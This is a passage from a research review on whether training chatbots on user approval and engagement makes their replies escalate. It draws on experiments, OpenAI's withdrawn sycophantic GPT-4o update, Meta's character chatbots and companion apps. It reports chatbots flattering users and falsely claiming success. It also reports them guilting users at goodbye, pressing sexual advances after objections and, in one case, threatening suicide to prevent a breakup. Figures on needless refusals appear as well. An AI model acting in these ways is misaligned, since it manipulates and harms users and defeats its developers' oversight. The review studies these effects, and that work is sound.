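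Kongsilp also tried using a separate model to judge from users' reactions whether they were satisfied. One version of this judge scored politeness as approval. It gave its top score when a shopper who had asked for loafers and received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying" and left. Three of the five models trained on that judge's decisions almost stopped buying anything after the first night.

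A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified far fewer polite complaints, and for two weeks four of its five models did nearly as well as those trained on true results. But clear verdicts were rare, so these models had only about two training examples a day. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, for unknown reasons.

Reading users' reactions carefully helps only if the users know what happened. In a customer service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking. They often sincerely thanked it for changes it hadn't made, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. After training on this feedback, the larger of the two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on the true results also lowered its score, to 13%, so bad feedback explains only part of the decline.

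More rounds of training on user feedback therefore don't always make output more extreme, and in this experiment they often made the models useless. But shopping for loafers has no obvious scale of intensity, so the experiment had little chance of detecting escalation. It is better evidence that the results of repeated training can depend on early accidents, as in Wei and colleagues' theory. Of the 20 runs that relied on users' reactions in the store, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less.

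### What a simulated audience leaves out

The four experiments differ most in how long training continued and in what the judge could reward.

| Experiment | Signal | Rounds | What rose | What fell | Real or simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Majority choice between two messages | One | Popularity, populism and misrepresentation; invented numbers in Qwen's posts | Invented numbers in Llama's posts | Simulated, with real people checking sales pitches |
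| Cheng and colleagues | A model's judgment of what is engaging | One | Engagement and polarization | Nothing on average, though a second objective halved the rise in polarization | No audience in training; human raters checked the results |
| Williams and colleagues | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Several, until ratings leveled off | Encouragement of harmful plans, false claims of success, political flattery | Warnings and admissions of failure | Simulated |
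| Kongsilp | A judge's reading of users' reactions | Nightly, for 14 to 60 days | Task success, at first | Task success, later | Simulated |

Simulated audiences may bias the results in either direction. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to using language models in research, simulated social media users tend toward consensus where real ones would keep arguing, because developers have trained the models to be helpful. The models also understate the differences between social groups. El and Zou's 20 personas may therefore have had more similar tastes than 20 real people, and may have undervalued a speech that thrilled a few voters and disgusted the rest. In that case, a real audience could push a model further toward populism than the simulation did.

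El and Zou also point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize a post that gets a death toll wrong, whereas their personas saw only the two posts. A model playing the audience may favor text that resembles its own, so part of the gain in popularity could come from the trained model learning to write like the model judging it.

None of the four experiments trained a model over many rounds on the choices of real people. Researchers could do this safely by choosing a harmless trait, such as how frightening a ghost story is. They could train a model for ten rounds on readers' choices and have independent raters score how frightening each version's stories are. They could run the experiment once with the same readers in all ten rounds and once with new readers each round. If the stories kept getting more frightening with new readers, training alone would be enough to cause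 escalation. If that happened only with the same readers, it would more likely be because they had grown used to being scared.

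## Chat products trained on user reactions: OpenAI and Meta

Companies have trained chatbots over many rounds on the reactions of millions of real people, which researchers have not done. They publish little about this training, and most of what they publish covers how much people used the product, with much less on what the chatbots wrote.

### An early trial at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used its users' behavior to choose replies. The chatbot was a small model trained on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. It wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. Only the reward model learned from users' reactions.

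The team built reward models from different definitions of a good reply. They tested each one on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
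| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. People ask for a different reply when the first one is bad, so avoiding bad replies may matter more for return visits than holding people's attention. Tests with star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies matters. A reward model that predicted the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be due to chance, while one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%.

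Irvine and colleagues did not measure the content of the replies, so their results can't show whether the longer conversations were also more romantic, sexual or emotional. They hoped to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, which they called a "data fly-wheel". Meta later built such a loop and gave it a similar name.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost immediately that it praised everything. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release and published two explanations.

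In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, saying it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, it had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

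An invented example shows how small changes can add up this way. Suppose a model starts out giving flattering and honest answers equally often. The main signal gives honest answers one point, users' thumbs give flattering answers one point, and thumbs carry a share *w* of the total weight. By the exponential formula, training then produces

$$\text{share of flattering answers} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-2w)/\beta}}$$

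At β = 0.1 and *w* = 0.3, about 2% of answers are flattering. A change that raises *w* to 0.4 increases the share to 12%, an increase that a quick test could miss. Three such changes together raise *w* to 0.6 and the share to 88%.

According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That makes it a case of rising emotional intensity as well as sycophancy, and it resembles the behavior Williams and colleagues produced by training on simulated thumbs-up feedback.

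### What the tests had shown

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone. No test that could block the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

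Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and learned more about those user tests. OpenAI had compared several candidates, including one known internally as HH. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. The team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

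Real users therefore rated a more sycophantic model higher and returned to it more often. This is some of the best evidence that approval and engagement can reward stronger output, at least when the output is flattery. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the size of the difference or tested a version of HH without the thumbs signal. Engineers had also been trying to improve the candidates' science and coding, so some people may have returned for better answers. But the teams that examined HH afterward concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

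The backlash suggests that flattery can go too far even for people who enjoy some of it. But people who complain on social media aren't typical users, and the same update had just won a test with ordinary ones. Someone may enjoy a private compliment, then find it ridiculous after seeing that ChatGPT praises everyone else too.

OpenAI's first repair was to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, on the Sunday night after the release. This removed much of the problem without retraining. So a company can partly offset a trained tendency within hours, and an outsider who sees a chatbot's tone change can't assume that training caused it.

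### Up, down and partly back

Escalation would require several bad updates in the same direction, and OpenAI released at least two. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at math, science and coding. Users who wanted those improvements therefore also got the sycophancy.

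A Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, a Greek newspaper, describes a larger role for users' choices. OpenAI showed people millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. Staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold, and OpenAI quickly restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

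In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). The article reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now get the benefits. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that the earlier shift to user feedback had given daily use "a 'wow' bump".

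This fits Tristan Harris's argument about competition quite well. OpenAI made its product milder, worried about losing users, and returned to the signal that had caused the trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it also let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Users can therefore choose a cooler chatbot, which brings the product closer to the view that users set the level.

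OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, partly because it had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. By then only 0.1% of users still used it each day. OpenAI introduced a new default model in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the new model asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, whereas HH tended to prolong conversations. It also draws on more of what ChatGPT knows about the user, which may be a risk because OpenAI found in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

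The model's behavior seems to have moved back and forth rather than escalating steadily, and people reversed it each time. Without the complaints in April, OpenAI would have had favorable user tests and no measure of sycophancy to weigh against them. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised that behavior problems can block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. How much that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because a company that judged it by daily return visits would have chosen HH again.

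### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta's account of its character chatbots is the fullest public record of repeated training for engagement. People create and talk to these characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the underlying model, released between March 2024 and March 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight after it, when the team could also learn from many public conversations.

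In each cycle, the team collected conversations with the current version, paid annotators to judge which replies were more engaging, and trained reward models on the results. It then trained a new version and compared it with the existing one for seven days, typically giving each to 10% of users.

Meta used two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at all:

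$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{days active}_i}{7} \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\text{total use}}{\text{number of people with any use}}$$

Depth can rise because light users leave, even if nobody sends more messages. If three people send 2, 10 and 18 messages, depth is 10. If the person who sent 2 leaves, depth becomes 14. Breadth would fall, so the two measures need to be read together.

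The table shows the results after launch. The last two columns give the win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. One reward model was trained on public users' conversations and the other on internal ones.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (unclear) | +3.5% (unclear) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
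| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (unclear) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (unclear) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (unclear) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

"Unclear" means that the margin of error includes zero. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their own figures show that six did, and only four of those had clear gains on both. If all the gains lasted and compounded, the eight versions would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%.

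Some of these gains may not have lasted, since the results of a seven-day test include the appeal of novelty. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the advantage of a warmer chatbot shrank over a month. Pictures contributed to the gains as well as better writing. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. Version 10 began sending them without being asked, which Meta considered the main reason for that version's gain. People can evidently use a chatbot more without its text becoming more intense.

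### What changed in the replies

The team also tracked the style of the replies, though not every measure for every version.

| Measure | First figure | Last figure |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with positive sentiment | 47.3% (version 1) | 63.0% (version 8) |
| Replies with a preachy tone | 26.9% (version 3) | 18.6% (version 6) |
| Replies with an emoji | 27.8% (version 1) | 16.7% (version 12) |
| Replies with a list | 3.9% (version 2) | 13.2% (version 15) |
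| Needless refusals of users' requests | 48.8% (version 9) | 20.4% (version 15) |
| Average length, in tokens (short pieces of text) | 51.9 (version 1) | 44.8 (version 15) |

The rise in positive sentiment resembles the cheerfulness that Han and colleagues got by training on hearts. But more than half of the rise came before launch, when the feedback came mostly from annotators and internal testers, and the sentiment figures end three weeks after launch. The later versions with the largest gains in engagement have no published sentiment score, so it is unclear whether the chatbot became more cheerful as it became more engaging.

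Nie and colleagues write that emoji use rose by 238.5%, with spikes in versions 11 and 12, and that they then reduced it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. In their detailed results, however, the share of replies with an emoji rose from 10.3% in version 9 to 20.2% in version 10, then was below 17% in versions 11 and 12, and there are no later figures. The 238.5% figure exactly matches the increase in lists, so it probably belongs to that measure. Emoji use may still have surged in another way, such as more emojis per reply, but the published figures don't confirm the surge or the correction.

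The model showed clearer signs of collapsing into an excited style. It overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", at rates of 4.1%, 3.3% and 3.2%. The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training data, which reduced their use in real conversations by 60%. Replies became somewhat shorter after launch as engagement grew, so longer replies did not drive the growth.

### The version that scored too well

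Version 12 is a commercial case of overoptimization. The reward model for public conversations gave it the highest win rate of any version, 70.7%. Among real users, breadth stayed the same and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error from 0.2% to 5.6%. The decline was small, but the reward model had predicted a substantial improvement.

The other reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor only 43.7% of the time, which was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had fitted the model too closely to one set of conversations. They decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%.

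The results don't support that exact ceiling very well. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to it, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, which came before the rule, had reached 66.5% and done very well. Disagreement between the two reward models looks like a better warning sign, although any rule based on only one failure is a guess. The gap between them was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

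Such a ceiling also limits the size of each step but not the total change. If eight successive versions each won 60% of comparisons with their predecessor on one fixed scale, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the last would beat the starting model about 96% of the time. The ceiling can prevent a sudden failure like version 12, but it would allow a slow drift toward flattery or sexual content as long as users kept rewarding each small step.

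### Keeping users' reactions at a distance

Meta had models that predicted whether a user would send a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Nie and colleagues used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies for rejection sampling, and decided against using them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

One reason was that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattering goodbyes are common. A model trained on those reactions would learn to flatter, and the team cited OpenAI's experience as an example of the same problem. People also give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question that came before it, so training on thumbs-ups discourages such questions. The predictors also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

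The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed a lot between uses of the product, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could therefore score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. If romance earned more approval, a chatbot trained on that score might escalate by turning other conversations romantic without being asked. Meta doesn't say which uses got the better ratios, so this risk is hypothetical.

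Han and colleagues, a different team at Meta, did train directly on users' heart reactions. They tested three versions of their model on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with giving no weight to predicted hearts, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Both weights lowered scores for helpfulness and safety. The researchers had found that replies likely to get hearts tended to score better on helpfulness but worse on safety. They considered the smaller weight a good compromise.

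A trait can become more common even when it is kept out of the reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to language models imitating the style of earlier messages in a conversation, since the training conversations contained emojis.

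Besides imitation, the reward model may have increased emoji use. Replies with emojis usually have cheerful wording too, and the reward model's input still included the wording. If it scored cheerful replies higher, training would have increased emojis along with them, as Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula predicts. Removing emojis from the training conversations without changing the reward model would help separate the two causes. The team has since started cleaning up those conversations but reports no such comparison.

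If imitation is the main cause, it creates a feedback loop that works whether or not anyone likes the result. When one version uses more emojis, its conversations contain more of them, and the next version trains on those conversations. Meta has good reason to train on recent conversations, which produced 10.6% more depth than older ones. The same loop could carry forward pet names or declarations of love. Something outweighed the loop for emojis, since a smaller share of replies contained them in version 12 than in version 1.

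### What Meta's record leaves out

Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting, because problems such as preachiness and needless refusals grew in some versions and shrank in later ones. Engineers made those corrections by tracking the problems and changing the data when they saw them. A trait that nobody tracked would not be corrected this way, and OpenAI's experience with sycophancy shows how easily a company can overlook one.

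Meta's published results include no measure of sexual content, violence, unsafe replies, sycophancy or emotional dependence for any version, so the claim of self-correction is untested for most kinds of escalation. The fall in needless refusals is welcome if the requests were harmless, but without a count of justified refusals, nobody outside the company can tell whether those fell too.

Meta required each version to pass automated safety tests and a review by people trying to provoke bad behavior. It also removed unsafe material from the training data and used filters to block unsafe prompts and replies during conversations. These measures limit what users see, but they can also hide a change in the model. If a new version wrote twice as many sexual replies and the filter caught them all, users would notice only that more of their messages went unanswered. The change would appear in the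 filter's counts, which Meta has not included.

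## What happens between companion apps and their users

Interviews, app reviews and donated chat logs fill in some of what Meta's figures leave out about replies. They cover other companion products, chatbots that people use mainly for company, romance or role-play.

An exchange with a companion app can intensify because the user asks for more, because someone wrote the character that way, or because training taught the model to escalate. Companies also add features that can intensify it, such as notifications and subscription offers. Only intensity that comes from training would show that preference optimization causes escalation, and most studies of companion apps can't separate it from the other causes.

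### Sixteen romances

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Six had used general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, instead of dedicated companion apps.

Several participants said the chatbot initiated intimacy. One woman's chatbot ended an essay by thanking its "human partner" and then asked if she was willing. A man set up a scene in which he and the character slept in separate rooms, but the chatbot had the character climb into his bed.

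Some of these moves were unwelcome. When one woman complained that her chatbot turned every subject sexual, it replied that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. When another woman wanted to break up, her chatbot told her it would kill itself.

These accounts are good evidence that chatbots sometimes escalate without an explicit request and continue after an objection. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online. The researchers also asked for excerpts from key moments, such as the start of the relationship and tense conversations, and almost any romance would seem to escalate steadily if one read only those moments.

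Chen and Hiniker conclude from interviews that companies design these products to hold on to users, but interviews can't establish that. One participant's chatbot boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages winning him back until she had to pay. The company may have planned that, or the model may just have been playing a jealous boyfriend. Other users sought stronger material. One man was drawn to the app Kindroid because it made explicit images that two rival apps wouldn't.

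### Complaints about Replika

Replika offers each user a single customizable companion. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 reviews of the app written between 2017 and 2023. They used software to select 35,105 negative reviews, then a language model and human checks to find 800 that complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Such complaints never made up more than 3% of a month's reviews, but few users write reviews, so this percentage is weak evidence of how many users experienced harassment.

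In 177 of the 800 complaints (22.1%), the reviewer said the chatbot kept making sexual advances despite objections. In 85 (10.6%), a safety measure had failed. Some people had downvoted the messages, typed "stop" or set the chatbot to act as a friend or brother, but it still flirted with them. Another 79 (9.9%) said the behavior began early, in one case within five minutes. Some reviewers said they were minors.

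People who choose a brother as their companion and downvote his flirting are not asking for romance, so their complaints are evidence against the idea that each user determines how flirtatious the app is. Training on user feedback could still have contributed. If most people who vote reward flirting, one person's downvotes will hardly change a model that everyone shares. Replika's chief executive wrote that by August 2021 the app was using a version of the language model GPT-2 that the company had tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues think the switch to this less constrained model may have led to more complaints.

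But complaints had already increased in 2020, as the app began to rely more on generated replies and less on scripted ones. They surged around September 2022, when the company let the companions send selfies, and peaked that December, when it extended erotic selfies to male companions. In 93 complaints (11.6%), the chatbot made a romantic or sexual approach that led to a subscription offer. A blurred picture that leads to a payment page is almost certainly a product feature rather than something a model learned from ratings.

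### Characters that users write

Character.AI users create characters by writing a name, a greeting and usually a description, and the company's language model plays the part. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected these texts for 5.8 million characters and analyzed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random.

| What the text set up | Popular characters | Random characters |
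|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsession | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

A model playing a character whose description includes "obsessive" and "will kill for you" will probably write intense replies even if its training never rewarded intensity. The suicide threat in Chen and Hiniker's study came from a character that a user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. The woman who received the threat didn't know the book.

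A preference for possessive and violent characters is only one possible reason for the difference. Popular characters may have longer descriptions, with more room to mention jealousy. They were also more likely to state a gender (88% against 76%), though that gap is proportionally much smaller than the one for attachment. Kieserman and colleagues measured popularity partly by the number of messages exchanged, which gives heavy users more weight. The website may also have made some characters more popular by promoting them.

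The site displays how many messages each character has exchanged, so creators can copy the popular ones, as Munger says YouTubers do. Characters could then become more intense from year to year even if the model stayed the same. Comparing character descriptions by creation date would show whether this has happened.

### Replies to a goodbye

A goodbye is an unusually clear sign of what a user wants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies to the goodbye for manipulation, such as guilting the user or hinting at a secret. Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5%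 on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies.

The manipulation appeared after only four exchanges, so it didn't depend on a long relationship or on a user who had pushed for intensity. The choice of characters may explain some of it, because the researchers picked popular ones on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Chai's result fits poorly with the idea that optimizing for engagement produces manipulation. The company had published its method of choosing replies that keep people talking, yet its app had the lowest rate among the five that showed any manipulation. This is weak evidence, since Chai's system may have changed in the two years between its paper and the audit.

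De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered the goodbye with one of six replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further seconds in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 |
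| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Protests that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a polite goodbye did. A developer who rewarded further messages would therefore be training the chatbot to manipulate people, though not necessarily to become more emotional, since the mild tease worked best and the most desperate plea worked worst.

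Curiosity explained much of the effect of the tease, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the other replies provoked. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. A developer who rewarded return visits might therefore train the chatbot to stop using such farewells.

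These participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and neediness may work much better on someone who is already attached. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete her companion app, but its emotional farewell made her "second-guess everything".

Some people also like certain kinds of manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Most resisted the tactics they recognized as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them as comforting, convenient or entertaining. If a product learned to identify these people, it could manipulate only them, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did with gullible users.

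### Who moves first in a long conversation

The most detailed turn-by-turn evidence comes from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people belonged to a support group, and all of their logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as the user's belief that they had made the chatbot conscious. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so this evidence is mainly about a general assistant that people used as a companion.

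*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label about 390,000 chat messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. This suggests that users initiated the romance, although the chatbot may already have expressed romantic interest earlier in the same conversation.

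Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romantic message may not be the cause, since people already absorbed in a conversation may both write more and become more romantic. If romantic messages do prolong conversations, training a model for longer conversations would reward them.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs to estimate influence in both directions. They marked whether each message endorsed a delusion, which 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' did. Their statistical model assumes that each such message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades:

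$$\text{influence after } n \text{ turns} = \beta \cdot 2^{-n/h}$$

Here β is the initial strength of a message's influence and *h* is its half-life, counted in turns taken by whoever is being influenced. The influence of successive messages adds up, and the total raises the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion.

| Whose messages influence whose | Strength β | Half-life *h* | Average total influence |
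|---|---|---|---|
| The user's influence the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 turns | 0.24 |
| The chatbot's influence the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 turns | 0.38 |
| The user's influence their own later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 turns | 0.39 |
| The chatbot's influence its own later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 turns | 1.09 |

User messages had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot's replies, but that effect faded almost at once, with practically none left after five turns. The chatbot's own messages kept the delusion going. About a quarter of their influence on its later replies remained after five turns, and on average they tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

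A chatbot can do this without any reward for delusions, by imitating its own earlier messages. Nie and colleagues explained the spread of emojis in Meta's chatbot the same way. Preference training may still make the chatbot more likely to agree with a strange idea when the user first raises it.

The estimates are observational, so they don't prove that one message caused another. If a conversation stays on faster-than-light travel for fifty messages, the chatbot's earlier messages will predict its later ones regardless of who keeps raising the subject. The labels record only whether a message endorses a delusion, so the count might not change when a user escalates from an odd theory of physics to believing they are a prophet. These 19 people came forward because something had gone badly wrong, so their conversations probably aren't typical.

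*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examines companion chats that users had shared. Users often brought up romance or sex and the chatbots played along, which suggests that users usually lead. But the chatbots wrote about these topics in richer and more expressive language than the users did. If a chatbot always answers a little more intensely than the user, and the user matches each new level, the conversation escalates even if the user makes every first move.

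### When Replika became milder

In early 2023, Italy's data protection agency barred Replika from using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The developers then restricted erotic role-play. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, harassment complaints fell significantly, which is fairly good evidence that a company can make its chatbot less intense when it wants to.

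The size of the fall is less certain, because the researchers measured complaints as a share of all reviews. Suppose 30 of a month's 1,000 reviews complain of harassment. If 2,000 angry users then post reviews demanding the old features back, the share drops from 3% to 1% even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Many users were upset, and De Freitas and colleagues describe their reactions as similar to grief. Some users had wanted the behavior that others reported as harassment, so no single level of it would have suited everyone. The relationship settings should have solved this, but reviewers said the chatbot ignored those settings.

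Reddit users are divided in the same way. *Technically Love* (2026) analyzes roughly 3,300 posts about romance with chatbots. People often complained when Replika or Character.AI seemed to tighten its limits on sexual, violent or emotional role-play. Yet 665 posts (20.2%) described risky or unwanted behavior, including unsolicited sexual advances. Kieserman and colleagues also found both kinds of complaint among Character.AI users on Reddit, many of whom wanted more sexual content. People who post there are probably more devoted than the average user, but their posts show that there is demand for stronger material and that a company can lose goodwill by removing it.

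### People who leave and people who stay

Many users don't become more involved over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people talked to a chatbot seven times over three weeks. They came to like it less and told it less about themselves. The appeal of warm chatbots faded similarly in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

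People who lose interest don't necessarily restrain the product, because they stop giving feedback once they leave and the developer learns from whoever remains. A chatbot could become steadily better suited to a small group of intense users while most people try it and give up.

Companion apps can also help their users. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that talking to a companion relieves loneliness. In Chen and Hiniker (2026), *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, the same 16 young adults reported better wellbeing and new social skills, but participants also said the relationship felt like a drug they couldn't quit and left them less interested in dating people.

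Evidence on longer use is less encouraging. In *Living with AI Companions*, sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people became less lonely after giving up AI. The effect was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but didn't depend on how long they usually used AI each day.

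*AI Companions* (Hancock, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford report, treats the overall effect on users as an open question. The report came out of a workshop that Anthropic helped organize, which included participants from OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. The participants disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play between adults and chatbots. The report urges companies to resist the incentive to maximize engagement.

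Users' wellbeing is a poor measure of whether a chatbot's outputs are escalating, because a chatbot could isolate someone over a year without changing at all, or cheer them up for a week while getting more intense every day.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Several families have sued Character.AI, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A court finding that the product had contributed to a death would not show that training on users' reactions had made the chatbot more extreme, because the character's description, the model's original training or a missing safeguard could also be responsible.

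Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18. A year later it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it was looking for a buyer. The platform was still running but would close if no suitable bid arrived. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney.

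The bankruptcy somewhat supports the argument that harmful output is bad for business. But the company also blamed high development costs, so it might have failed even without the lawsuits.

### What only the companies can check

Outsiders can read a companion's replies when users share them, but they can't see which reactions the developer rewarded, what hidden instructions the model received or what the filters removed. They also rarely see complete conversations from ordinary users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that AI companies guard this data and that recent usage reports from two of them don't mention erotic conversations. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful conversations with independent researchers, including borderline cases that nobody reported.

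A company with these records could find out fairly easily what is intensifying the exchange. It could have a simulated user continue real chats at a constant level of intensity. It would run each chat with and without the character's description, on versions of the model from before and after preference training. If the replies intensified only when the description was present, the character's author would be responsible. If they intensified only after preference training, that would be direct evidence that training causes escalation within a conversation. If they never intensified, users had probably been raising the level. Running the same chats on every past release would show whether the model had become more extreme over time.

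## Image generators tuned to what users like

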